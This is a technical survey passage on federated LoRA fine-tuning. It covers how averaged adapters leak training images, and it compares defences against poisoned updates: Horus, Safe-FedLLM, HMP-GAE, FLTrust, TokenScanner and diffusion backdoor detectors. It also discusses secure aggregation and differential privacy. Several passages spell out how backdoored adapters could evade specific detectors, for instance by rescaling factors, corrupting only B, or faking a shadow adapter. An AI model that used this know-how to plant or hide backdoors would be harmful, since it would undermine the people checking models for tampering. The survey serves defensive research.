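Averaging can protect a client only from parties that see just the shared adapter, such as other clients, outsiders and, under secure aggregation, the server. No published study appears to have tested whether an averaged LoRA adapter for an image generator reproduces training images or likenesses, or reveals which images were used in training.

Averaging should impair the recovery of exact copies most, because they depend on fine details learned from only one client. It dilutes those details just as it dilutes a backdoor. FineXtract could amplify what remains, but it would also amplify the other clients' changes.

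This dilution matters less over many rounds, because clients keep training the shared adapter on their own pictures and it gradually approaches an adapter trained on everyone's pictures together. The closest available evidence for this case comes from Wu and colleagues, who mixed unrelated pictures in one training set. Combining five photographs of an object with five paintings cut the loose extraction rate from 55% to 18%, but the generator also learned its subjects less well. Combining artists had a less consistent effect. The rate was 22% for one artist, 20% for two and 23% for five, while the average similarity of the extracted pictures fell from 0.449 to 0.388.

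A face that only one client has will probably blend with the other clients' faces. Grävinghoff and colleagues mixed the raw weights of two face adapters in varying proportions and got a smooth series of plausible faces between the two people. A blend of ten people might not be recognisable as any of them. However, all their adapters used the same trigger word. If each client chooses its own, the shared adapter may keep the faces separate, and repeated training could make each one recognisable. Yao's encoder learned from adapters that each had a single subject, so an attacker would probably need to retrain it on averaged adapters, which the attacker could make from public pictures.

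A likeness that many clients share should survive averaging better than one that few share, because the clients' updates reinforce one another. This is not guaranteed, at least for learned tokens, since the clematis was lost in the RELIC experiment.

Membership is probably the hardest to hide by averaging, because the attacker only needs to detect a small difference in how well the model fits a picture. LoFIT's weak result on pretrained Stable Diffusion suggests that a very large pool of training pictures hides individual ones well. A federation of five artists with four paintings each has only 20 pictures, so its model is much more like the fine-tuned models on which LoFIT succeeded.

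## Defences against poisoned adapter updates

A server needs access to individual uploads to screen out poisoned adapters, and it needs the same access to reconstruct private pictures. Most of the defences below therefore stop working if secure aggregation hides the uploads. Some defences check for unusual updates during federated training, and others test a finished adapter or the pictures it produces.

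### Scoring the A matrix

*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Horus, a defence that assesses each client using only its A matrix. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, A changed less than B from round to round and differed less between clients. B varied so much among honest clients that a test based on it would often flag an honest client as malicious.

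In each round, the server takes five steps:

1. It computes the singular values of each client's A, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions, and divides them by their sum.
2. It adds up the five largest to get a share R, and computes the entropy H of all of them, which is high when they are nearly equal.
3. It scores each client by its distance from the round's averages:

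   S = λ|(1 − R) − mean(1 − R)| + (1 − λ)|H − mean(H)|/sd(H)

4. It drops every client whose score is above the 95th percentile.
5. It averages the remaining As and Bs separately, with more weight for clients whose leading directions match those of the last shared adapter.

Ten clients, two of them malicious, trained rank-8 adapters in the first and last layers of their classifiers. The attackers tried to lower accuracy by flipping labels or by manipulating their updates in one of five ways. On CIFAR-10, with moderately different data on each client, Horus reached 46% to 57% accuracy, beating the next best rule for each attack by 0.6 to 4.8 points. Under one attack, its accuracy was 48.4% when the score used adapter matrix A, 37.6% when it used matrix B, and 39.8% when it used both.

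The filter probably accounts for only part of Horus's protection. Among ten clients, at most one can score above the 95th percentile, so at least one of the two attackers passes the filter in every round. When there is no attack, Horus still drops an honest client in most rounds.

An attacker who corrupts only B would pass the filter, because the score does not depend on B. The weights in step 5 use B only through its leading right singular vector, which has r entries and contains no information about the layer's output. Replacing B with −4B changes at most the sign of that vector, which Horus ignores. The attacker would keep an honest client's score and weight while pushing the shared adapter backwards at four times normal strength. Two such attackers could roughly cancel eight similar honest clients.

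An attacker can also evade the defence by spreading the change over both factors, as long as the change to A preserves its singular values and leading direction. The score depends only on the relative sizes of those values, so the attacker can still change which input features A responds to. Zhang and colleagues tested neither attack.

### Training a classifier to recognise bad updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, chose the other factor, B. They found that changes in B in a language model's first layer clearly separate clients with harmful training data from honest ones. The two findings are compatible because Horus compares clients with different architectures, whereas Safe-FedLLM learns to recognise bad updates to one particular model.

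Before federated training, the server trains adapters on both harmless and harmful conversations and fits a logistic regression to the results:

s = σ(aᵀx + c)

Here x contains the first layer's changes in B, scaled to length 1, a and c are learned, and s is the estimated probability that the update is malicious. The server then multiplies each client's weight in the average by a safety factor, which it can compute in three ways:

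- The step-level version classifies the adapter after every local training step and uses the share of steps that look harmless, with less weight on older rounds.
- The client-level version scores only the final upload and averages the results over rounds.
- The shadow-level version has each client train a second adapter that the server uses only for detection. If a share ρ of its steps looks malicious, the factor is (1 − ρ)⁷.

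If the average factor in a round falls below 0.2, the server discards the whole round. The first two versions stop updating their factors after 20 rounds, because the adapters drift away from the examples the classifier learned from.

Ten clients, each with 500 conversations, trained rank-8 adapters for 100 rounds, and three clients took part in each round. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a pattern-matching test classified as safe when three of the ten clients trained on harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset. DnC is an existing filter that looks for outliers along the updates' main direction.

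| Defence | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| FedAvg | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| DnC | 60.0% | 80.6% |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 91.9% | 97.9% |

The shadow-level version kept the model as safe as one that had not been attacked, even when half the clients were malicious in the Llama tests. It caught at least 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. The other two versions did well on Llama but worse than DnC on Qwen in this test. All three versions made training about 3% longer, and the shadow adapter doubled the memory needed.

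These results assume that malicious clients have bad data but run the training program as instructed. A client that controls its own software could train the shadow adapter on harmless conversations and upload a harmful main adapter, and the best version of the defence would not detect it. The client could also poison later layers but not the first. It could even enlarge its upload without changing its score, because the defence scales x to length 1.

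The classifier was also trained on the same datasets used for the attacks, though on different examples. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may not transfer to another base model and that all clients must start from the same randomly initialised adapter. A server could train a similar classifier for Stable Diffusion by making its own poisoned adapters. These would have to cover many targets, because an attack that turns cars into cats changes different weights from one that adds a logo to sportswear.

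### Comparing the products

HMP-GAE, from the group behind the AugMP attack, examines the product BA. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, link clients into overlapping groups, so that the server can judge each update against several others at once:

1. For every adapted layer, the server computes how the client changed the shared product:

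   Uₖ = (α/r)(BₖAₖ − BA)

2. A neural network condenses these changes, together with a summary of the client's previous round, into a short vector.
3. The server groups each client with its nearest neighbours and repeatedly mixes information within the groups.
4. A decoder tries to reconstruct from the vectors which clients belong together.
5. Each client gets an anomaly score ζ that rises with the decoder's errors on that client and with sudden changes since the last round. The server multiplies its usual weight by exp(−ζ/τ), where a smaller τ gives a harsher penalty.

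The server trains the network from scratch on each round's uploads, so it needs neither clean data nor examples of attacks. As in the AugMP tests, two of the seven clients were malicious, and the models learned to classify texts by topic over 50 rounds. The attackers could send any update within a fixed distance of the shared adapter.

| Average accuracy | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | FLTrust | HMP-GAE |
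|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, Qwen-2.5 | 85.7% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| AG News, Llama-3.2 | 89.2% | 89.6% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, Qwen-2.5 | 54.1% | 60.4% | 56.5% | 61.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers, Llama-3.2 | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 66.5% |

HMP-GAE leads by about one point each time. The comparison includes neither an undefended model nor an unattacked one, so it does not show how much damage any defence prevented. The weights each rule gave clients on AG News are more informative. HMP-GAE cut both attackers' weights to nearly zero and kept all five honest clients. FoolsGold also suppressed the attackers but excluded an honest client for most of training. Multi-Krum included attackers in some rounds, and FLTrust gave attackers weights that overlapped with those of honest clients.

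Checking products takes more memory and computation if the server writes them out in full. A rank-4 adapter for the attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 has about 0.8 million numbers, but its products have 93.5 million, or 374 MB per client. Multiplying the factors is quick, but HMP-GAE then has to feed the result to a neural network. If that network condensed each client's products to 64 numbers, its first layer would need about 6 billion weights, seven times as many as the U-Net. The paper describes the detector's input in its experiments as the flattened low-rank upload, so the tests may have used the factors instead of the products.

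A rule that needs only distances and angles can use the r-by-r formula instead. Comparing two of these adapters takes about 3.2 million multiplications. All the comparisons among ten clients' adapters and the shared adapter take about 210 million, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

A poisoned update can pass a check on the product BA and still distort the shared adapter if the server then averages B and A separately, as HMP-GAE does. Suppose five equally weighted clients have the same B and A, but one uploads 100B and A/100. Its product is still BA, so it passes any check on products. The averages become 20.8B and 0.802A, which makes the shared product 16.7 times too large. The server can prevent this by averaging the products instead of the factors, or by freezing A, as FFA-LoRA does.

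### Keeping a clean reference set

FLTrust compares each update with one that the server trains on its own clean data. *Federated Art Chase*, written for a summer school in October 2026, tests FLTrust on a classifier for ten kinds of sketch. Clients train only the final layer of the image network, so the experiment covers federated fine-tuning but not LoRA or image generation.

Malicious clients added a small white pattern to 20% of their training sketches and labelled them as donuts. They otherwise followed the protocol. The server kept 1,000 sketches from the model's original training as its clean set. After 50 rounds, the backdoor had these success rates:

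| Malicious clients | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLTrust | Attackers' weight, FedAvg | Attackers' weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

FLTrust also reduced the error rate from 12.6% to 0.8% when three clients tried to train the model to label circles as donuts. It lengthened each run by about 6% without measurably reducing accuracy. It gave almost no protection when every client was malicious, because there were no better clients to favour.

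FLTrust never rejected a client. It roughly halved the attackers' weight, but the backdoor's success rate fell much further, probably because FLTrust also shrinks large updates to the length of the server's own update. With five attackers, the success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50. Each setting ran once, and the attackers did not try to evade the defence. FLTrust did worse against HMP-GAE's attackers, who stayed close to the shared adapter, which suggests that evasion could work.

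For an image generator, the clean set would be captioned pictures like the clients' own. Hospitals might use a public collection of chest X-rays. A group of artists has no obvious equivalent, and FLTrust could reject honest artists whose styles the server's pictures do not cover. The random noise and timesteps in diffusion training would make honest clients' updates even less similar to the server's. Giving everyone the same noise and timesteps would help, but it would also make gradient inversion easier.

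The server's clean set also has to contain examples that counter the backdoor. The malicious clients' sketches were 80% clean, so their updates still pointed in largely the same direction as the server's. In MasqLoRA, 70% of the training examples are clean, and a server without "cool car" in its captions has no examples that contradict the other 30%. FLTrust's limit on the length of updates may therefore be more useful than its trust score, because an attacker has to enlarge its adapter to overcome dilution by honest clients.

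All of these defences reduce the weight of whole clients. *ProtegoFed* (2026) considers federated language models in which the poisoned examples are scattered among honest clients' data. Excluding every affected client would also discard most of the good data, so the defence has to filter individual examples.

### Scanning an adapter for its trigger

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) is the most relevant test for image generators, though it does not involve federated training. It checks a finished text-to-image adapter for backdoors by measuring how the adapter responds to every token in the text encoder's vocabulary. The method does not require knowing the trigger or generating any images.

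The method relies on the same effect as caption recovery: training leaves traces of the prompts' text vectors in the cross-attention layers. If the vector h for a trigger appears in many training prompts, its traces accumulate:

ΔW ≈ −η(Σᵢ δᵢ)hᵀ

where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the gradient at the layer's output. The finished update therefore responds strongly to the trigger and weakly to unrelated words. The scanner puts each token w into four simple prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and computes

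S(w) = median of ‖ΔW_K h(w)‖ · ‖ΔW_V h(w)‖

over the prompts and the layers' key and value matrices. It then divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the 20 highest. The result is 0.25 if all 20 are equal and approaches 1 if a few tokens dominate. For adapters that change the text encoder, it also measures how far each token's vector moves. It flags an adapter that scores at or above the 90th percentile of known clean adapters.

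This checks the product BA but takes little compute, because the server can multiply h by A and then by B without computing BA itself. Once the models and token vectors are loaded, a scan takes about 0.4 seconds, or 3.4 seconds with the text encoder.

Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular clean ones for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scanner caught 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the clean ones:

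| Attack | Backdoors detected | Trigger token among top five |
|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, objects | 100% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, styles | 100% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common words | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, passwords | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling, two versions | 100% | 100% |

These results show that secret passwords are much less safe for the attacker than the earlier failed search for PoisonLoRA's triggers suggested. A server could scan every client's upload in each round and test the most suspicious tokens by generating a few pictures with them.

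False alarms would be a problem if the 11% rate applied to federated clients. With ten honest clients and independent errors, the server would flag at least one client in about 69% of rounds. The false-alarm rate may be lower in practice, since the scanner flagged none of the clean adapters that Liu and Zhang trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones. But an artist who ties a style to an unusual word could also trigger a false alarm, because this creates a strong response to one token. Clients could declare such words in advance, so that the server investigates only undeclared ones.

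An attacker who knows about the scan could try to evade it by mentioning the trigger in fewer training prompts, which generally lowers the trigger's rank, or by spreading the backdoor over many tokens. Such spreading happened unintentionally in a test on newer generators, where the password "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens. Detection suffered until Liu and Zhang compared the top 1,000 tokens instead of the top five. The scan also does not cover self-attention layers and cannot find the noise patterns that *DataStealing* uses as triggers.

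### Inspecting the generated pictures

Other detectors run the generator and look for signs of a backdoor in its pictures. UFID generates pictures from variations of a prompt and treats unusually similar results as suspicious, because a backdoor tends to produce its target whatever the rest of the prompt contains. *BlackMirror* (2026) looks for differences between the prompt and the picture. In the attacks it covers, words such as "kitty" or "latte" make the generator draw a fixed object, such as a hacker, in any context. Both methods need only the generator's output, so a client could use them on the shared model.

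*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third approach, NDDL, which summarises the attention patterns, the encoded image and the predicted noise at each denoising step. A small network learns from ordinary prompts to predict how this summary changes from one step to the next. For a new prompt, the detector averages the network's prediction errors over short runs of steps and flags the prompt if the largest average exceeds a threshold.

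The tests covered five backdoors on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. For MasqLoRA, the only backdoor based on a LoRA adapter, UFID classified 68.1% of prompts correctly and NDDL 98.2%, while guessing would get 50%. Across all five attacks, UFID scored between 52.7% and 71.5%, and NDDL between 96.8% and 99%.

Such scores depend heavily on which ordinary prompts the test uses. NaviT2I, which looks for unusual neuron activity, classified 91.3% of the MasqLoRA prompts correctly in the same tests. When Liu and Zhang used ordinary prompts that contained the adapter's own activation word, NaviT2I detected only 52.4% of triggered prompts for MasqLoRA's object backdoor. Liu and Zhang's test is more realistic because federated users would often type such words.

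The larger problem is that all these detectors judge one prompt at a time, so they can find a trigger only if someone supplies a prompt containing it. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) also calls the large number of possible triggers a major difficulty. The text encoder's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens. At one second per picture, testing each token once would take nearly 14 hours per adapter, and testing every ordered pair would take about 76 years. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that untested prompts are safe.

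Checking each prompt when a user submits it makes more sense for secret triggers, because the attacker has to reveal the trigger to use it. This protects a generator that runs on a shared server, but not one that the attacker can download and use to retrieve stolen pictures in private.

Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. DIFFDEFEND, from *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026), does this for patterns hidden in the starting noise. A backdoored network has to carry the pattern τ from one denoising step to the next, so on average

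M(ε + λₜτ, t) ≈ λₜ₋₁τ

where M is the network's output and λₜ sets the pattern's strength at step t. The defence searches for a τ that satisfies this at several steps, generates pictures from noise containing it, and checks whether they all look alike. The paper reports nearly 100% detection on three kinds of diffusion model. It also removes the backdoor by training the model to match a clean reference, a role that the public base model could play for an adapter.

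DIFFDEFEND is the defence that most closely matches the triggers in *DataStealing*, but finding one of that attack's many trigger patterns would not reveal the others. The DIFFDEFEND paper also warns that its approximation may fail for text-to-image models.

### The defences compared

None of these tests covers federated training, LoRA and image generation together.

| Defence | Model type | LoRA | Federated | Attacks faced | Result |
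|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horus | Image classifiers | Yes | Yes | Label flipping and five attacks on accuracy; 2 of 10 clients | Highest accuracy in 49 of 54 settings |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | Language models | Yes | Yes | Harmful training data; 20% to 50% of clients | Safe answers on Llama up from 51.7% to 91.9% with 30% malicious |
| HMP-GAE | Language models | Yes | Yes | Updates within a distance limit; 2 of 7 clients | 0.7 to 1.2 points more accurate than the next best rule |
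| FLTrust | Sketch classifier with a trainable final layer | No | Yes | Backdoor and label flipping; 10% to 100% of clients | Backdoor success down from 21.9% to 1.8% at 30% malicious and from 31.3% to 4.0% at 50%; little effect at 100% |
| TokenScanner | Text-to-image diffusion | Yes | No | Seven kinds of text trigger | 96.6% detected, 11.0% false alarms |
| UFID | Text-to-image diffusion | One attack of five | No | Five kinds of text trigger | 52.7% to 71.5% of prompts classified correctly |
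| NDDL | Text-to-image diffusion | One attack of five | No | Five kinds of text trigger | 96.8% to 99% of prompts classified correctly |
| DIFFDEFEND | Diffusion models | No | No | Triggers in the starting noise | Nearly 100% detected |

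## Defences against reconstruction, and their conflict with poisoning defences

The server averages the clients' adapters, so it needs only their sum. Secure aggregation gives the server this sum without showing it any single upload. Differential privacy adds enough noise that no single picture has much effect on what an attacker sees. Both methods make poisoned updates harder to find.

### Secure aggregation

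Suppose three clients want to add the numbers 5, 2 and 8, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits, so that 115 becomes 15. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask: 40 for clients 1 and 2, 13 for clients 1 and 3, and 75 for clients 2 and 3. One client in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Value | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40 +13 | 58 |
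| 2 | 2 | −40 +75 | 37 |
| 3 | 8 | −13 −75 | 20 |

The uploads add up to 115, so the server gets 15, the correct sum. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing from the 58 alone, since random masks could have turned any value into 58.

In practice, a client rounds every number in its A and B matrices to a whole number, multiplies the result by its number of pictures, and then masks it. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols let the remaining clients help the server remove them. The number of client pairs grows from 45 with ten clients to almost 500,000 with 1,000.

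LoRA complicates secure aggregation because the server can sum the As and the Bs but cannot compute the sum of the products BA from those totals, so the averaging error remains. FLoRA's stacking and LoRA-FAIR's correction both need individual matrices. Clients could upload the products instead, but for a rank-4 adapter on Stable Diffusion v1.5 that makes each upload more than 100 times as large. Freezing A requires much smaller uploads, because the sum of the Bs then determines the sum of the products.

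### What secure aggregation leaves exposed

The sum still contains information about private pictures. If every client takes one step of plain gradient descent, the sum of their gradients is the gradient of one large batch, so eight clients with one picture each would give the server the same kind of gradient as a batch of eight. The server can still try gradient matching on this sum, but a larger batch makes it much harder. In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, the GGSS-R attack reconstructed faces from an image classifier's gradients at 41.1 dB for one picture, 24.5 dB for two, 17.5 dB for four and 12.1 dB for eight.

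Small groups get little protection, and a dishonest server can make a group smaller than it looks. It can enrol fake clients, whose uploads it knows, and subtract those uploads from the sum. It can also compare rounds. If ten clients take part in one round and only nine of them in the next, the difference between the two sums approximates the missing client's upload, especially late in training, when updates change little between rounds.

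Secure aggregation also does not protect the shared adapter after averaging, so other clients and outsiders can still search it for likenesses or test whether a particular image was in the training data.

### Clipping, noise and the meaning of ε

Differential privacy can protect the released model as well. In the usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the client computes a separate gradient gⱼ for each picture in a batch of b, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds Gaussian noise:

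g̃ = (1/b) [Σⱼ gⱼ · min(1, C/‖gⱼ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

Clipping limits each picture's contribution to C, and σ sets how much noise covers a contribution of that size.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one picture. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The small allowance δ is often 10⁻⁵. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray was in the training data. If we ignore δ, the result of training can raise that belief to at most 73% if ε is 1, 95% if ε is 3 and 99.995% if ε is 10. An ε of 10 therefore guarantees very little in the worst case, though real attacks usually fall short of the bound.

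The guarantee usually covers one picture. If a photographer trains on five pictures of her daughter, the ε for all five is five times as large. The larger value applies to an attack that recovers the daughter's likeness, because all five pictures contribute to that likeness.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) distinguishes local from global differential privacy. With local privacy, each client runs DP-SGD itself, which is practical only if the client has many examples. With global privacy, clients upload ordinary updates, and the server clips them and adds noise to the total. Global privacy can protect a client's whole dataset from outsiders, but not from the server.

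Secure aggregation can reduce the noise that each client must add. If ten clients mask their uploads, each can add about 32% of the required noise, because the noise from all ten adds up to the full amount in the sum. Without masks, each client must add the full amount, and the sum contains about 3.2 times as much noise as necessary.

### Noise in both LoRA factors

Adding noise to both matrices of an adapter changes the product in three ways:

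(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A

Doubling the noise doubles N_B A and B N_A but quadruples N_B N_A. This last term exceeds N_B A when the noise is larger than the typical entry in A, and exceeds B N_A when the noise is larger than the typical entry in B, which happens immediately because B usually starts at zero. The noise also accumulates, so after T steps it has grown by a factor of about √T in each matrix and about T in their product.

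FedAvg averages A and B separately, which with n clients divides the noise in each matrix by √n and so divides N_BN_A by n. An exact average of the products BA divides N_BN_A only by √n. Correcting the error from separate averaging can therefore leave more of this noise in the shared model, unless the clients freeze one matrix.

*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* proposes LA-LoRA, in which each client trains B on odd steps and A on even steps, so no single step adds noise to both matrices. But the noise from an odd step stays in B and multiplies the noise that the next step adds to A, so N_BN_A does not disappear. Alternating probably helps because each new gradient depends on the noise already in the other matrix and can partly correct for it.

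LA-LoRA also smooths the noisy gradients by replacing each entry with an average of itself and its neighbours, weighted 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. This roughly halves independent noise and does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it also blurs the real gradient.

The main tests used image classifiers. Eight clients with very different data trained rank-16 adapters for 100 rounds, with four clients active in each round. These are the accuracies for Swin-B, the larger of the two models:

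| Method | CIFAR-100, ε = 3 | CIFAR-100, ε = 1 | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 3 | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on both matrices | 56.5% | 56.0% | 30.6% | 30.2% |
| FFA-LoRA | 62.1% | 61.9% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| RoLoRA | 68.0% | 67.9% | 44.2% | 43.9% |
| LA-LoRA | 75.3% | 74.6% | 62.0% | 60.7% |

LA-LoRA clearly performs best, but noise may not be the main reason. Going from ε = 3 to ε = 1 requires about three times as much noise, yet no method loses more than 1.3 points, so something else must explain most of the gaps between methods. The same study found that alternating made the gradients of A and B more alike even without privacy noise. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 3, each part of the method helped on its own. Alternating raised accuracy from 30.6% to 53.1%, and smoothing raised it to 49.9%.

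These values of ε apply to outsiders who see only the final model. For the server, the study gives

ε_server = ε√(N/q)

where N is the number of clients and q is the share active in each round. With eight clients and half of them active, an ε of 1 becomes 4. In the study's language-model tests, with 20 clients and a fifth of them active, it becomes 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest against the party best placed to invert gradients.

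Evidence on whether freezing A helps is mixed. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* found that FFA-LoRA, which freezes A, did no better than ordinary LoRA, with or without privacy, although it could beat full fine-tuning. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) criticises training A and B in fixed alternation because this ignores their different roles. Its method instead chooses which matrix to train in each layer as training proceeds.

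### Image quality with private adapters

Single-party experiments give a better idea of what differential privacy does to generated pictures. Tsai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, pretrained a latent diffusion model on ImageNet and then used DP-SGD to train LoRA adapters on faces. They also tried textual inversion, which learns only a new word, on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table gives FID:

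| Method and pictures | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, CelebA at 64 by 64 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 | – |
| LoRA, CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 17.2 | – |
| Textual inversion, faces at 512 by 512 | 72.6 | 64.9 | 48.9 | 41.1 |

Textual inversion did badly even without noise. The effect of privacy is clearer in a test of LoRA on CIFAR-10, where classifiers trained on the generated images reached 79.9% accuracy without differential privacy, 74.0% at ε = 10 and 67.8% at ε = 1.

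Gan and colleagues left clipping and noise out of their *DataStealing* tests because both harm diffusion training. Tsai and colleagues' results suggest that the harm is much smaller when only a small adapter is trained on top of a pretrained model. The adapter's size matters because every extra parameter receives noise. On the 64 by 64 faces, rank 16 gave an FID of 8.4, compared with 10.0 at rank 8 and about 9 at ranks 32 and 64.

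Tsai and colleagues also reduced the randomness of diffusion gradients by averaging them over several noisy copies of each picture before clipping. The average counts as one contribution, so this can be done without weakening the privacy guarantee. Using four copies instead of one lowered FID from 12.3 to 8.4 but increased the time per epoch from 22 to 70 minutes.

*DP-LDMs* (2023) fine-tuned attention layers without LoRA and reached an FID of 15.6 at ε = 10 when generating 256 by 256 faces from text. Tsai and colleagues' LoRA adapters had a lower FID than that method in direct comparisons on faces.

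CelebA contains more than 200,000 faces, which makes it easier to hide any one of them. In *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026) tested private collections of only 128 images, which is closer to what a small federated client has. They trained LoRA adapters for a diffusion model that generates 64 by 64 images without prompts. With DP-SGD, FID rose sharply once ε was 16 or lower, even though an ε of 16 offers almost no formal protection.

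Their alternative avoids training on the private pictures. A network φ turns each picture xₙ into a short vector, and the client clips these vectors, averages them and adds noise ξ once:

E = ξ + (1/N) Σₙ clip(φ(xₙ))

A second network, trained on public data, turns E into a complete LoRA adapter. Picture quality stayed nearly the same down to about ε = 1. The noise shrinks in proportion to the number of pictures N, and affects a short vector instead of a whole adapter.

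The test was unusually favourable because the public and private pictures were two halves of CIFAR-10. A hospital might find similar public X-rays, but an artist with a new style would have no similar public pictures to use. The method suits federated use in one respect, because E is an average that clients could compute together with a single secure sum. Nishikawa and colleagues did not test this.

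### Training an adapter to hide membership

*Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that conceals, without adding noise, which pictures were used for training. During training, a small attack network uses the generator's loss on each picture to predict whether that picture is in the training set. The adapter learns to generate good pictures while making those predictions inaccurate.

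Their first version, MP-LoRA, adds the attacker's success G to the ordinary diffusion loss L. This made training unstable and spoiled the pictures. The stable version, SMP-LoRA, minimises a ratio instead:

L / (1 − λG)

where λ sets how much weight privacy gets. (The full formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Luo and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion v1.5 to several datasets:

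| Dataset | FID, LoRA | FID, SMP-LoRA | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, SMP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 0.20 | 0.32 | 82.3% | 52.0% |
| CelebA, larger subset | 0.53 | 0.59 | 92.8% | 51.9% |
| Animal faces (AFHQ) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 88.2% | 56.0% |
| Everyday scenes (MS-COCO) | 0.37 | 0.72 | 80.4% | 46.1% |

Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time, so on average the attack is nearly useless against SMP-LoRA. SMP-LoRA raised FID by between 11% and 95%, while MP-LoRA's FID on Pokémon was 2.10. FID values below 1 are far lower than usual for such models, so the calculation probably differs from the standard one, and these scores are comparable only with one another.

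An attack with a low average success rate can still identify some training pictures. On a small set of faces, at a threshold where 5% of pictures outside the training set were wrongly identified as part of it, the attack correctly identified 17% of the training pictures with SMP-LoRA, compared with 81% with ordinary LoRA. SMP-LoRA has no formal privacy guarantee. The attack network in the main tests resembled the one used in training, though SMP-LoRA also reduced leakage to two different attacks. Luo and colleagues did not test whether SMP-LoRA prevents the recovery of likenesses, or what a server could learn from updates sent during training.

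### Removing noise with a diffusion model

Diffusion models can remove noise, which makes them well suited to reconstructing pictures from noisy gradients. GGSS-R starts with random noise and runs a pretrained diffusion model. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean picture, calculates the gradient that picture would produce, and steers the next step towards a better match with the client's noisy gradient.

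The attack targets image classifiers and uses a diffusion model trained on faces. It reconstructed CelebA faces at 256 by 256 pixels from a small convolutional network, one picture at a time:

| Variance of the gradient noise | PSNR |
|---|---|
| None | 41.1 dB |
| 0.0001 | 28.0 dB |
| 0.001 | 24.1 dB |
| 0.01 | 15.0 dB |
| 0.1 | 9.0 dB |

Light noise leaves a recognisable face, while heavy noise stops the attack. At a variance of 0.01, GGSS-R beat the next best method by only 1.1 dB. The scores for noisy gradients come from the best point in each run. The reconstruction improves at first, then gets worse as it begins to fit the noise, and a real attacker can't tell when to stop without the original image.

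The GGSS-R experiment adds noise without clipping and without a stated ε, so it shows the risk of adding noise without calculating the privacy it provides. No denoiser can weaken a valid differential privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers anything an attacker might compute from the noisy result.

The attack's success also depends on the model. Even without gradient noise, the attack reached only 10.8 dB on ResNet18, a deeper classifier. Nobody appears to have tried it on LoRA gradients from an image generator.

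Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, propose NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient and keeps the angle between the true and noisy gradients fixed, so training can still make progress with strong noise. They report a better balance of privacy and accuracy than existing defences on classifiers, including one for chest X-rays. However, the noise shrinks with the gradient, whereas differential privacy needs noise whose size does not depend on the private data. NODE's protection against inversion also depends on assumptions about how the gradients are distributed.

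### Why privacy hampers the search for poisoned updates

Secure aggregation hides individual uploads, so the server cannot apply Krum or similar rules to them, and a malicious client can enlarge its adapter without limit. The server can still check the average with tools that inspect a finished adapter, such as TokenScanner, but averaging may have weakened the signs of a backdoor. Even if the server detects an attack, it cannot tell which client to exclude.

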